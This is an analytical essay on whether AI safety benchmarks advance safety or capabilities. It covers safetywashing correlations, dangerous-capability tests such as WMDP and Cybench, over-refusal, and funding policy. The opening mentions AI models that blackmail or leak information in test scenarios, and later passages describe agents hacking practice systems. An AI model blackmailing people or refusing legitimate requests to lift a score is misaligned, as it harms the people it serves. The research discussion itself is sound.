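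The estimated correlation also varied with the choice of models in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44%. When Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation was −16%, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that the relationship changed.

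When the *Safetywashing* team announced its results in adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a commenter argued that a benchmark's correlation with capabilities describes how AI has developed so far more than it describes the benchmark. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so the two can rise together without either causing the other. Testing more models with strong safety training could also lower the correlation. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on the models and capability benchmarks chosen, and said the team did not claim the correlations would persist.

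Another commenter pointed out that a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. If scores rise steadily with capability, from 90.0% for the weakest model to 90.5% for the strongest, the correlation is 100%, but no company could advertise the improvement as a breakthrough. Checking for safetywashing therefore also requires looking at how much the scores vary.

Successful safety research could also raise the correlation. adamk and colleagues say the ideal is a training recipe that makes as many safety properties as possible improve along with capabilities. If companies adopted a jailbreak defence that worked better in larger models, the correlation for jailbreak benchmarks would change from negative to positive because a safety method had worked. Researchers could then reasonably move on to another problem, but they would be wrong to conclude that the benchmark had only ever measured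 capabilities.

### What the correlation leaves open

The capabilities correlation shows whether a benchmark's scores track capabilities, at least for the models tested. People who apply the safety-versus-capabilities test usually want to know instead whether the methods that would raise the score would also raise capabilities, or whether publishing the benchmark speeds up capabilities. The answers to these three questions can differ for the same benchmark.

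A high correlation is some evidence that general improvements, such as training a larger model on more data, would raise the safety score. Ren and colleagues strengthened this evidence by comparing safety scores directly with training compute, which had a 79.8% correlation with MT-Bench scores. But other methods might raise the same safety score without making the model more capable.

The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is a good example. It is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. After the team reversed the scale to make higher better, its correlation with accuracy on MMLU was 95.5%. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly but always claims to be 90% sure. Its score has two parts:

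(0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25

The first part measures miscalibration, and the second depends on how often the model is right. A developer can rescale the model's confidence to 70%, which removes the first part and lowers the total to 0.21. The model still gives the same answers, so it is no more capable. A different model that is right 90% of the time, with 90% confidence, scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Accuracy explains most of the differences between models, but a researcher working on one model can still improve its Brier score through calibration alone. Ren and colleagues accept that the metric may isolate calibration when researchers hold the model constant.

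They reply that researchers stop following such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early work on how well image classifiers handle blurred and damaged pictures used metrics that adjusted for general ability, but later work gradually stopped using them. They therefore prefer metrics with the adjustment built in. For calibration, they recommend a measure based only on the first part of the Brier score, which had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. This is sensible advice for benchmark designers, but the argument relies on a prediction about how people will use the metric, which does not follow from the correlation itself.

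A benchmark's low correlation with capabilities is weaker evidence about methods. Suppose every current model forgets its instructions after several hours of work. A benchmark for obeying safety rules during long tasks would then have a correlation near zero, because strong and weak models would both fail. Better memory might fix this, and it would also make the models much more useful for ordinary work. Researchers could not learn this from existing models, because none has better memory yet.

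The correlation is even less informative about the effects of publishing a benchmark. A benchmark has the same correlation whether its creators publish it or keep it secret, but a secret benchmark cannot attract investment or help a rival developer. Publishing another programming test might change nothing even if the test correlates almost perfectly with capabilities, while publishing a test of a rarer skill with a much lower correlation might lead several companies to start working on that skill.

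Ren and colleagues recognise that benchmarks create competition between developers and provide information that can guide policy, but neither effect appears in a matrix of scores. Their main advice doesn't depend on whether a benchmark should be published. They argue that if a safety property already improves as models become more capable, safety researchers should spend their time on problems that will remain. This is an argument against wasting effort. Building a benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities could be a poor use of a safety researcher's year without bringing dangerous AI any closer.

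### Tests of dangerous skills

A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to track capabilities. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. *Safetywashing* reversed its scores, so that wrong answers counted as safer, and found correlations with capabilities of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. The paper concluded that WMDP was not prone to safetywashing.

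That conclusion is right about advertising, because a company whose new model knows more about weapons can't present this as a safety improvement on a test that rewards ignorance. But if the researchers had counted right answers instead, the correlations for the same questions and models would have been 87.5%, 81.1% and 86.0%. A developer who wanted a model to have this knowledge could use the questions just as easily under either scoring rule.

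The negative correlation also depends on what developers have done so far. The commenter who questioned the method noted that if companies start using unlearning, which removes selected knowledge from a model, the most advanced models could become the safest on WMDP. The benchmark's correlation with capabilities would then turn positive. A researcher would have to compare the same model before and after unlearning to find out whether it damages the rest of the model's knowledge.

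*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues) measures hacking skill with 40 tasks from four professional competitions in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a secret string. The fastest human team on each task took between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours. In one task, an agent has to find a username and password in a website's code, then exploit a separate flaw in the second stage of the login. The researchers told the models that they were cybersecurity experts assessing a system, and recorded only five refusals, all by one model. The best model they tested in 2024 solved 17.5% of the tasks without help.

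They describe such agents as useful for both defence and attack. A company can hire someone to break into its own network and report the weaknesses, while a criminal can use the same skill to steal from it. They hoped that policymakers, AI companies and researchers would use the benchmark to track the risk. They released the code because, with the models of the time, their tests had revealed no significant danger and they expected the release to help security more than it harmed it.

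One developer might respond to a high Cybench score by restricting access to its model or adding safeguards, while another might use the tasks to build a better hacking agent for a security product or a government. The correlation between Cybench scores and general capabilities would be the same in both cases, so we can't use it to predict whether the benchmark will advance safety more than capabilities.

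*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, argues that a performance score describes what a model can do, while a safety score involves a judgement about harm. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than GPT-2, but it may be less safe, because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. The ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone cause harm. Only 38% of the benchmarks in the review based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

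A weak model can therefore look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the other benchmarks in the study by Wang and colleagues, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models by this measure, and it was also among the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. Its safety score may reflect failed attempts as much as refusals. In that case, the score would fall if the model became more capable, even if it were no more willing to do harm.

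The amount of harm also depends on what people ask for. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a collection of real conversations, such requests made up about 0.05% and 0.14% of the total. Multiplying the share of requests the model did not refuse by how common they were gives an estimated exposure of about 1 in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 15,000 for hate or toxicity. The refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but the estimated exposure differs sixfold. A comparison across models does not show how often users make each kind of request.

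### Testing the cheapest way to raise the score

The best way to make the safety-versus-capabilities test work for benchmarks is probably to apply it to the easiest method of raising a benchmark's score. The benchmark's creators would ask whether that method improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Developers under pressure to raise the score have an obvious reason to choose the easiest method. *Safetywashing* already uses similar reasoning when it predicts that people will improve a popular metric that is highly correlated with capabilities just by making models more capable.

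For several benchmarks, it is possible to make a reasonable guess:

| Benchmark | A cheap way to raise the score | Likely effect on general capabilities | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Rescale the model's confidence | None | More reliable confidence |
| TruthfulQA | Use a more capable model | Large gain | Fewer false answers, more potential for misuse |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Refuse more requests of every kind | Less helpfulness | Less misuse, but also less help for people who need it |
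| R-Judge, scored by F1 | Call every record unsafe | None | None |
| WMDP, scored for ignorance | Decline questions on these subjects | Small loss | Less help for weapon-makers |
| Cybench, scored for success | Practise on similar hacking problems | Gain in programming and security skills | Depends on who uses the model |

The guesses can conflict with the correlations. R-Judge's F1 score follows MMLU closely, but a model can score fairly well without judging the records. About 52.7% of them are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues compared scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

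Asking for the easiest way to raise a score therefore helps identify bad benchmarks as well as risky ones, and their creators can often fix the flaw before release. R-Judge could report balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on safe and unsafe records, so that a model giving the same one-word answer for every record would score only 50%. Other researchers have addressed excessive refusal by building benchmarks of harmless requests that a model should accept. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores for refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on these benchmarks, so a developer who wants good scores on both needs a method that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

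The approach also lets researchers make a before-and-after comparison again, so they don't have to assume that what distinguished past models will also distinguish future ones.

However, a benchmark's creators do have to know which method raises its score with the least effort. That is easy for calibration, where researchers already have good techniques, but hard for a problem nobody has solved. People create benchmarks for such problems partly in the hope that someone will invent a method. If a benchmark for detecting deception has no known solution, its creators can't test how a solution would affect capabilities. Benchmarks for unsolved problems may be the ones that safety researchers most want.

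The cheapest way to raise a benchmark score also varies between developers and over time. A large company that is about to release a more capable model gets a higher TruthfulQA score at no extra cost, while a university group that can't afford to train a larger model might study honesty instead. Training a model on similar questions may be cheaper than either, and may improve little besides the score. A safety technique can be expensive at first and become the obvious choice after someone publishes the code.

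The large company would have trained the more capable model whether or not TruthfulQA existed, so the benchmark did not cause the gain in capabilities, even though improving capabilities is the cheapest way to raise the score. To blame the benchmark, one would have to show that it led the company to train a larger model or to train it sooner. The relevant costs are the extra ones a developer would pay because of the benchmark, and these are harder to estimate than the total cost of a method.

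Finally, the approach relies on the assumptions that developers want a higher score and that this is the main way the benchmark will affect them. The first assumption fails for Cybench if a developer is trying to limit its model's hacking skill. The second fails if an investor sees a graph of rising scores and pays for more computing power, since the investor does not need an easy method of raising them. Measuring the easiest method can therefore show how one likely response would change a model, but someone still has to predict how people will respond.

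## Must the test count what other people do with a benchmark?

Suppose a nonprofit publishes 200 tasks that test how well AI agents can do AI research, with an automatic grader. One company trains its models on the tasks. An investor sees scores rising and puts more money into AI. A government sees the same scores and makes developers ask permission before they automate their research. Publishing the benchmark may have changed many models through these responses, even though running it does not change the model being tested.

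Whether this benchmark passes the safety-versus-capabilities test depends on which of these events count. A narrow rule counts only direct effects, so the company, the investor and the government are irrelevant. A middle rule also includes uses that the benchmark's creators could reasonably have foreseen. A broad rule includes every consequence, weighted by its probability. The broad rule best fits the purpose of differential progress but is the hardest to apply.

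### The narrow rule

The argument for the narrow rule is that researchers should answer only for what they themselves do to models. A benchmark's creators write tasks and a grader, which change no model. If a company later trains on the tasks, the company chose to do so and caused the stronger model. By this reasoning, the creators have added nothing to capabilities, so their benchmark passes the stricter version of the test, which only requires researchers to avoid capabilities externalities.

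Every other benchmark passes too, including one for designing biological weapons. A dangerous training method that nobody has applied yet also passes. If a researcher publishes a recipe for teaching models to attack power grids, publication alone changes no model, and any later change happens because somebody decided to use the recipe.

Supporters could reply that a method's direct effect is whatever it does to a model when someone applies it, and that the researcher can measure this on a small model before publishing. This reply works for the training recipe. But people can apply a benchmark that has a grader either by running it or by training on it, and only training changes the model. Anyone who says that training is the application that matters, because companies will probably do it, is counting what other people do.

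The narrow rule also depends on the claim that the company, because it chooses freely, causes what follows and the benchmark's creators do not. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended a similar principle, that the link between an act and a later harm breaks if something abnormal happens in between and explains the harm, or if another person deliberately brings the harm about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of someone who wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route along a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path caused the injury. But if a passer-by deliberately throws the walker in, it is natural to blame the passer-by instead.

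People do seem to think this way. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, found that work in experimental psychology supports both of Hart and Honoré's main principles, abnormality and choice. But evidence about how people assign blame doesn't show that a funder should use the same principles to decide which research to pay for.

The principle also fits benchmarks badly. A company that trains on public tasks does so deliberately, but doing so is normal. Whether it deliberately caused the outcome depends on how the outcome is described. The company meant to build a more capable model, but it no more meant to bring dangerous AI closer than the benchmark's creators did. Its choice therefore breaks the link between the benchmark and the capable model, but not obviously the link between the benchmark and the danger. The canal case raises a similar difficulty, because it is unclear whether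 falling in and being pushed in are two different risks or one.

The law also often holds people responsible for what others freely do, if they encouraged it, helped with it or provided the opportunity. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of responsibility is causal. Either way, creators who release a benchmark hoping that developers will compete on it are encouraging that competition, and can't easily dismiss it as a decision by strangers.

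Hart and Honoré were also writing about how courts assign responsibility for harm that has already happened, whereas the safety-versus-capabilities test is for choosing research beforehand. If a funder knows that a company will train on a benchmark's tasks, the fact that the company would deserve the blame does little to help the funder decide whether to support the benchmark.

Someone can be responsible for a harm without making any difference to it. If two hunters independently shoot the same person at the same moment, both are responsible for the death, although the victim would have died even if one of them had stayed at home. Differential progress, however, depends on the difference an action makes. If a company would have built the same model using other tasks, the benchmark added nothing to that model's capabilities, even if the company trained on it heavily.

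### The middle rule

*The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, by the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003), is a better starting point because it asks what researchers should think about before they act. She argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider unintended results, and she borrows two terms from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. People are reckless when they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent when they create one unknowingly but should have known. For example, if a landowner burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads, he was reckless if he thought of the danger and went ahead anyway, and negligent if it never occurred to him.

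There is an argument for the middle rule if scientists have this duty, the duty extends to what other people do with their results, and a benchmark's creators can foresee some of those uses.

Some scientists have denied that they have the duty. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1947 that people trying to understand nature could accept no handicaps. Douglas replies that knowledge does not outweigh everything else, since nobody lets scientists test chemicals on children even though this would produce knowledge. She adds that outsiders could take over the duty only by supervising every decision in the laboratory, which would end the independence scientists value. Often only the people doing the work can see the danger. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, the physicist Hans Bethe investigated whether the explosion could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and worked out that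 it could not.

A benchmark, however, affects models only through people's decisions, unlike a spreading fire or a burning atmosphere. Douglas discusses a case of this kind in Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, about experiments that make viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Someone who used the published results to release such a virus would deserve the most blame, but the scientists might deserve some too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee. This seems more reasonable than an all-or-nothing rule, since a company can be fully responsible for training on a benchmark while the benchmark's creators still bear some responsibility. John Forge reaches a similar position in *The Responsible Scientist*. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks scientists are responsible for outcomes they foresaw or could have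 foreseen, as well as those they intended.

Douglas thinks it is easier to establish what scientists can foresee than what most people can, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work with each other. AI safety researchers have argued in public for years about whether benchmarks speed up AI, so one who publishes a benchmark today can hardly say that the possibility never came up.

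### How likely a use has to be

A rule about foreseeable uses needs some standard of likelihood, and the US government has written one for biology. Dual-use research is work done for legitimate purposes that people can use for good or for harm. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) singled out research that was "reasonably anticipated" to produce something a person could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. To count as reasonably anticipated, an outcome had to be one that people with relevant expertise would generally expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident of it, but the standard excluded outcomes that were "technically possible, but highly unlikely". A 2012 definition, which ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* reproduces,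 had covered only results that someone could misapply "directly". (ASPR is the federal agency that prepares for health emergencies.)

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy on July 20, 2026. The U.S. government will no longer fund experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in any of several listed ways, or run a substantial risk of doing so, if they could seriously harm society. Experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous in these ways need an independent review first. Funding agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. An earlier suspension of federally funded work that might be dangerous continues until the new system is in place.

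The new policy defines "has the potential" in almost the same words the old one used to define "reasonably anticipated", a phrase the new policy does not use. But the category that requires review is worded "could potentially result in", which the policy does not define. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will make the rules harder to follow.

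Neither policy was written for AI benchmarks, and the 2026 policy does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The 2024 definition is still the better model for the middle rule, because it concerns what other people might do with the results. The 2026 policy mostly concerns what an experiment does to a pathogen, although the harms it covers can include the release of dangerous information.

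Under the 2024 standard, the people who built the 200 AI-research tasks should expect companies to train on them, because the tasks are public, the grader works, and turning them into a training environment takes little modification. They should also expect investors to notice the scores, as some noticed METR's graph. But an investor who reads a graph and buys shares isn't misusing anything, so the middle rule can cover the effect on investment only if it uses the government's standard of likelihood without the requirement of misuse.

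Some effects would still fall outside the rule. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a passenger who misses a flight because someone wrongfully delayed him, takes a later one and dies when it crashes. He would have lived without the delay, but nobody could have expected the delay to make a crash more likely. Similarly, an engineer reading a model's failed attempts at a benchmark might happen to think of a much better training method. It is fair not to blame the benchmark's creators for that. But if one benchmark in fifty leads to an accidental discovery like this, a funder who pays for a hundred should expect about two.

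Creators who foresee a use also may not know how large its effect will be. They may be nearly certain that companies will train on their tasks but have no idea whether this will matter, given how many similar tasks the companies already own. The middle rule helps a researcher list the effects, but the researcher must still estimate how much each adds to safety or capabilities.

### The broad rule

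The broad rule follows from the reason for wanting differential progress, which was Bostrom's concern about the order in which technologies arrive. If protections come too late, it doesn't matter whether the dangerous model got its abilities from a published training method, from practice on a benchmark, or from chips bought with money invested because of a graph. A rule that covers only some of these routes could allow research that makes the dangerous model arrive sooner.

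*Measuring is not enough anymore* uses the broad rule when it argues, while acknowledging uncertainty, that work like METR's time-horizon graph increases the risk from AI overall. As evidence that the graph matters to investors, it quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote in November 2025 that global stock markets had come to depend on the graph. A social media post that was perhaps partly a joke is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

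Some supporters of the safety-versus-capabilities test object to going this far. A series of essays on "pragmatic AI safety", which uses the same anomaly-detection plot as Hendrycks and Mazeika, concedes that safety research can speed up AI even if it adds no capability. Companies are more willing to deploy a system that seems safe, so making systems safer could bring dangerous AI closer. The series considers this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and argues that worrying about every such effect "proves too much". Merely discussing the risk of catastrophe draws attention to AI, which may lead to investment that speeds it up. Anyone who refused to do anything that might indirectly speed up AI would therefore have to stop warning people about the danger.

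The objection defeats a rule that forbids any research with harmful side effects, but it is much weaker against a rule that weighs those effects against the benefits. Under the broad rule, a public warning about AI may lead some listeners to invest in it, which is a harm, and others to take precautions, which is a benefit. The warning passes if the benefit is larger. Someone could even conclude that certain warnings have done more harm than good, which would be unwelcome but not absurd.

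The writers' claim that the commercial effect of safety is very small is also an estimate of an indirect effect. It may well be right, but anyone who leaves out an effect because it is small has already had to consider its size, as the broad rule requires.

### A forecast that small changes can reverse

The more serious trouble with the broad rule is that nobody can estimate the relevant numbers precisely. Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose the AI-research benchmark has a 20% chance of bringing dangerous AI two weeks closer, because companies train on it and investors notice it. The expected cost is

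0.20 × 2 weeks = 0.4 weeks.

Suppose it also has a 2% chance of persuading a government to pass a regulation that delays dangerous AI by 30 weeks. The expected gain is

0.02 × 30 weeks = 0.6 weeks.

The benchmark passes the test because its average net gain is 0.2 weeks. If the chance of the regulation is 1% instead of 2%, the expected gain before losses falls from 0.6 weeks to 0.3. The benchmark then has a net loss of 0.1 weeks and fails. The break-even chance is 0.4/30, or about 1.3%.

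The chance of a speed-up is uncertain as well. With the two-week and 30-week figures held fixed, the expected gain in weeks varies like this:

| Chance of the speed-up | 1% chance of regulation | 2% chance of regulation | 3% chance of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| 20% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 30% | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |

Experience would not quickly show how likely a benchmark is to lead to a regulation. Suppose funders had paid for 100 similar benchmarks and none had led to one. If each benchmark independently had a 1% chance, the probability of this result would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the chance were 2%, it would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. A hundred failures would therefore favour the lower figure by less than three to one.

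People who follow the subject disagree about this probability by much more than a factor of two. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, an online discussion from 2026 (EV means expected value), one commenter did not think people paid attention to benchmarks in the way that matters. In this commenter's experience, safety researchers raise concerns about a danger that a benchmark reveals, and the people with real power ignore those concerns. The commenter had not talked to politicians about AI, but guessed they were more interested in obvious abilities than in scores. Someone who agrees might put the chance of regulation at one in a thousand. The expected gain would then be 0.03 weeks, and the benchmark would fail the test in every row of the table.

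The three rules give different results for this benchmark. Under the narrow rule, it has no effect and passes the stricter test. Under the middle rule, the 20% speed-up counts, but a 2% chance of regulation may be too unlikely to be reasonably anticipated. If so, only the loss of 0.4 weeks remains, and the benchmark fails. Under the broad rule, it passes by 0.2 weeks. A cut-off for unlikely events can therefore bias the result against a benchmark whose harms are small and likely and whose benefits are large and rare, or in a benchmark's favor if the rare event is a burst of investment.

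Leaving indirect effects out because they are uncertain amounts to assuming that they add up to zero, which is also a forecast and usually a worse one than a rough guess. It is more sensible to calculate the result with several plausible sets of numbers. The broad rule gives a useful answer if nearly all of them agree on whether the benchmark passes or fails. Here the sign of the result keeps changing, so nobody knows whether the benchmark passes.

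### Counting benefits and harms in the same way

People often apply one rule to the effects they like and another to the effects they don't. A critic may blame a benchmark for the investment it attracted but attribute any resulting regulation to the government. A supporter may credit a benchmark with the safety research it inspired, but say that companies that trained on it made their own choice.

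Neither position is consistent. If the investment counts because publishing the benchmark made it more likely, the regulation counts for the same reason. If the benchmark isn't treated as a cause of a stronger model because someone else's free choice came in between, it can't be treated as a cause of a new safety method that also depended on someone else's free choice. Honoré saw that his principle limits credit as well as blame. He argued that without some such limit, a student's success in an examination would belong equally to the parent, the teacher and whoever paid the grant. The creators of a safety benchmark are in the teacher's position. If they want credit for what others achieve with their tasks, they have to accept some responsibility for the harm others do with them.

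The pragmatic AI safety essays are inconsistent on this point. They recommend designing new safety metrics because of the effort these attract, which is an indirect benefit, but they dismiss concern about indirect harms as a kind of oversensitivity. Treating the two differently would require evidence that the harms are smaller.

Benefits have to count for something, though harms may deserve more weight because it is worse to endanger people than to fail to help them. Douglas mentions a philosopher who judges risks by duties as well as by costs and benefits. But in one of her examples, a driver who speeds through a city to get a badly injured person to hospital is justified because of the benefit, and a driver who does it for fun is not. A footnote in the 2026 policy on pathogens also says that possible contributions to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm to society.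 Critics of the policy stress such benefits. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American microbiologists' society ASM thinks that stopping some of this research will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

Benefits and harms can be treated alike even if they aren't equally large. Companies can react to a benchmark in weeks, while a law may take years. A critic can count the possible regulation, decide it is too unlikely to matter, and still oppose the benchmark.

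To be consistent, the test must also treat benchmarks and training methods alike. It is unfair to judge RLHF by two scores on the same model but METR's graph by how venture capitalists behaved. If the investment that followed METR's graph counts against the graph, the investment that followed ChatGPT counts against RLHF, in proportion to how much RLHF contributed. If the later alignment research that Christiano hoped for counts in favour of RLHF, any safety research that used METR's measurements counts in favour of those measurements.

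Indirect effects deserve more time when assessing a benchmark than when assessing adversarial training. Leaving them out probably changes little for adversarial training, but a benchmark has no effects to judge apart from what other people do with it. Someone could therefore apply the same rule to both, such as "count every effect large enough to change the verdict", and still investigate the benchmark for much longer. A short investigation wouldn't be enough for RLHF, though, because its indirect effects may have been larger than its direct ones.

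The most defensible version of the test therefore uses the broad rule and starts with the foreseeable effects. A benchmark's creators would list the uses that experts expect, including the good ones, and add any unlikely effect big enough to change the result. The same procedure would apply to a training method. The test would still give no clear answer for many benchmarks, but people who disagreed about them would at least be considering the same effects.

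### Cotra's survey

Ajeya Cotra applied something close to the broad rule in 2023, when she was a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. She wanted to pay researchers to better measure what systems built from language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, for much the same reasons as Christiano, but thought the benefits were larger. She thought good measurements would help convince people that powerful AI was coming soon, if it was, and would let developers and governments tie precautions to particular levels of ability.

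Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each start a project alone, the one who does so is likely to be the one who most overestimates its benefits. A harmful project can then go ahead even though most informed people would have advised against it. She therefore asked 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and 30 of them replied. They were to ignore whether the money or her time could do more good elsewhere, and judge only whether the programme would do more good than harm:

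| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions were less favourable. Only 16 instinctively liked the idea, and 11 felt torn or found it complicated. So at least nine people ended up in favour without instinctively liking it. This suggests that many of them saw drawbacks but decided the benefits outweighed them.

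Nate Soares, who answered "no idea", doubted the benefits more than he feared the acceleration. He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would give people a false sense of security and fail to measure the real problems. Even accurate results might not help, he thought, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities arrived. He expected developers either to carry on or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down sharply. He would have preferred work on hard limits on AI capabilities and on other ways of building AI. He said evaluations could help people set and enforce such limits, but he did not expect people to use them that way. In the invented forecast, his argument would lower the 2% chance of a useful regulation.

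Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on how the money would be spent. He thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training advanced language models on many different game environments, because this would develop their ability to act independently. He thought smaller training runs, costing less than about $1 million, were probably good on balance. His concern would change the estimated speed-up. It also shows that two projects in the same programme could have opposite effects, so a single verdict on "benchmarks" can be too coarse. Jonathan Uesato was positive, and even more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations, which he thought focused more on safety and advanced capabilities less overall.

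The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not alone in thinking the programme worthwhile. This would be true even if all 17 people who did not reply had opposed it, because opponents would then have numbered 18 out of 47, or 38%.

The choice of the 47 people matters more. Cotra picked them herself, although she tried to include academics, employees of AI companies, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI. She invited respondents to suggest others, but nobody did. All 47 worked on AI risk, so the survey left out people such as investors and officials, who might have better judged the effects on investors or governments.

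The respondents also knew that Cotra wanted to launch the programme, because her email began by saying so, and the survey was not anonymous. One commenter pointed out that she had a lot of influence over funding in the field and argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. People who hope for a grant may hesitate to tell a funder that her plan is harmful. Cotra's husband, Christiano, was also a respondent, and he ran the organisation that ARC Evals then belonged to. Cotra disclosed this and barred ARC Evals from applying.

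Respondents also didn't estimate how much good or harm the programme would do. "Positive" meant that a respondent was as confident as they ever got about disputed questions of AI strategy. Some people are never much more than 55% confident about such questions, so they could have answered "positive" while thinking the programme nearly as likely to do harm as good. Of the 30 respondents, 25 rated their views as largely independent of other people's. But people who have read the same arguments can independently make the same mistake, especially about something as hard to predict as a government's response to a benchmark.

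## How the ambiguity affects what is classified as safety research

Funders and prize judges have to write eligibility rules and choose winners before people agree on how benchmarks affect AI. Their choices help determine which benchmarks other people regard as safety research.

### The National Science Foundation's exclusion

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds basic research, invited proposals for making machine-learning systems safe. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years. Open Philanthropy, a partner in the programme, gave NSF $5 million for it, and NSF later announced awards worth $10.9 million.

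NSF would not consider proposals that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard performance measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. For example, a more accurate medical classifier makes fewer dangerous mistakes, but a proposal offering only greater accuracy would not have qualified. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly advise safety researchers to leave accuracy to others.

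In an online discussion of the programme, one participant said that NSF had ruled out research with high capabilities externalities. Another replied that the exclusion was much narrower and covered only work that makes a system safer by making it more competent on standard measures. On this reading, a project could still qualify if it improved a model's awareness of its own situation, or produced insights into how models work that help capabilities more than safety.

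The reply is right about the wording. NSF's exclusion concerns how a project improves safety and doesn't limit how much it improves capabilities. Suppose two tools for inspecting a model's internals find the same dangerous flaws, but one also shows engineers how to halve the cost of training. The exclusion would apply to neither tool, since neither improves safety by raising standard scores. Only the tool that doesn't reduce training costs would clearly pass the safety-versus-capabilities test.

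The exclusion hardly affects benchmarks, since they don't improve a system's performance by themselves, but other parts of NSF's call do affect them. NSF argued that testing a system on a fixed set of examples gives only limited assurance of how it will behave in unprecedented conditions. It wanted projects to advance both the design of safe systems and methods for showing they are safe, so a benchmark on its own would have been a poor fit. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, without giving a reason. A test of how well a model resists deliberate attacks might therefore have been ineligible, although few people would call it capabilities research.

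### Open Philanthropy's agent benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) launched the programme that Cotra had surveyed people about. It awarded $25 million before closing the call in July 2024. Each project had to produce a set of tasks in which an AI agent acts on something outside itself, such as the internet, along with results for at least one baseline agent.

Open Philanthropy would not fund projects whose main aim was a better agent, though it accepted that some grantees might improve agents incidentally while establishing a baseline. It also excluded tests like MMLU, which requires only written answers; HarmBench, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests; and ETHICS, which concerns values. But it would accept tests like MLAgentBench, in which an agent does machine-learning research, such as improving a smaller model's performance.

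A funder worried about catastrophes from AI therefore paid for tests of skill and excluded tests of morality and resistance to misuse from the same call for proposals. It said it wanted to know how well agents do real work when they don't refuse it. It hoped the results would bring sceptics and worried experts closer to agreement about what agents would soon be able to do. Like Cotra, it thought the benefits for policy outweighed the risk of speeding up dangerous AI.

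*Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for a webinar about the call, suggests reducing the risk by keeping some benchmarks unreleased.

### The dispute over OpenDevin

defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, objected that at least two of the grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. One was a grant of $1,045,620 to Princeton University for a software-engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who describes his goal as building intelligent agents. The other was $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for research led by Graham Neubig. Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, a company whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software on its own. A comment under the post said that the grant seemed to fund OpenDevin directly, and asked for more transparency.

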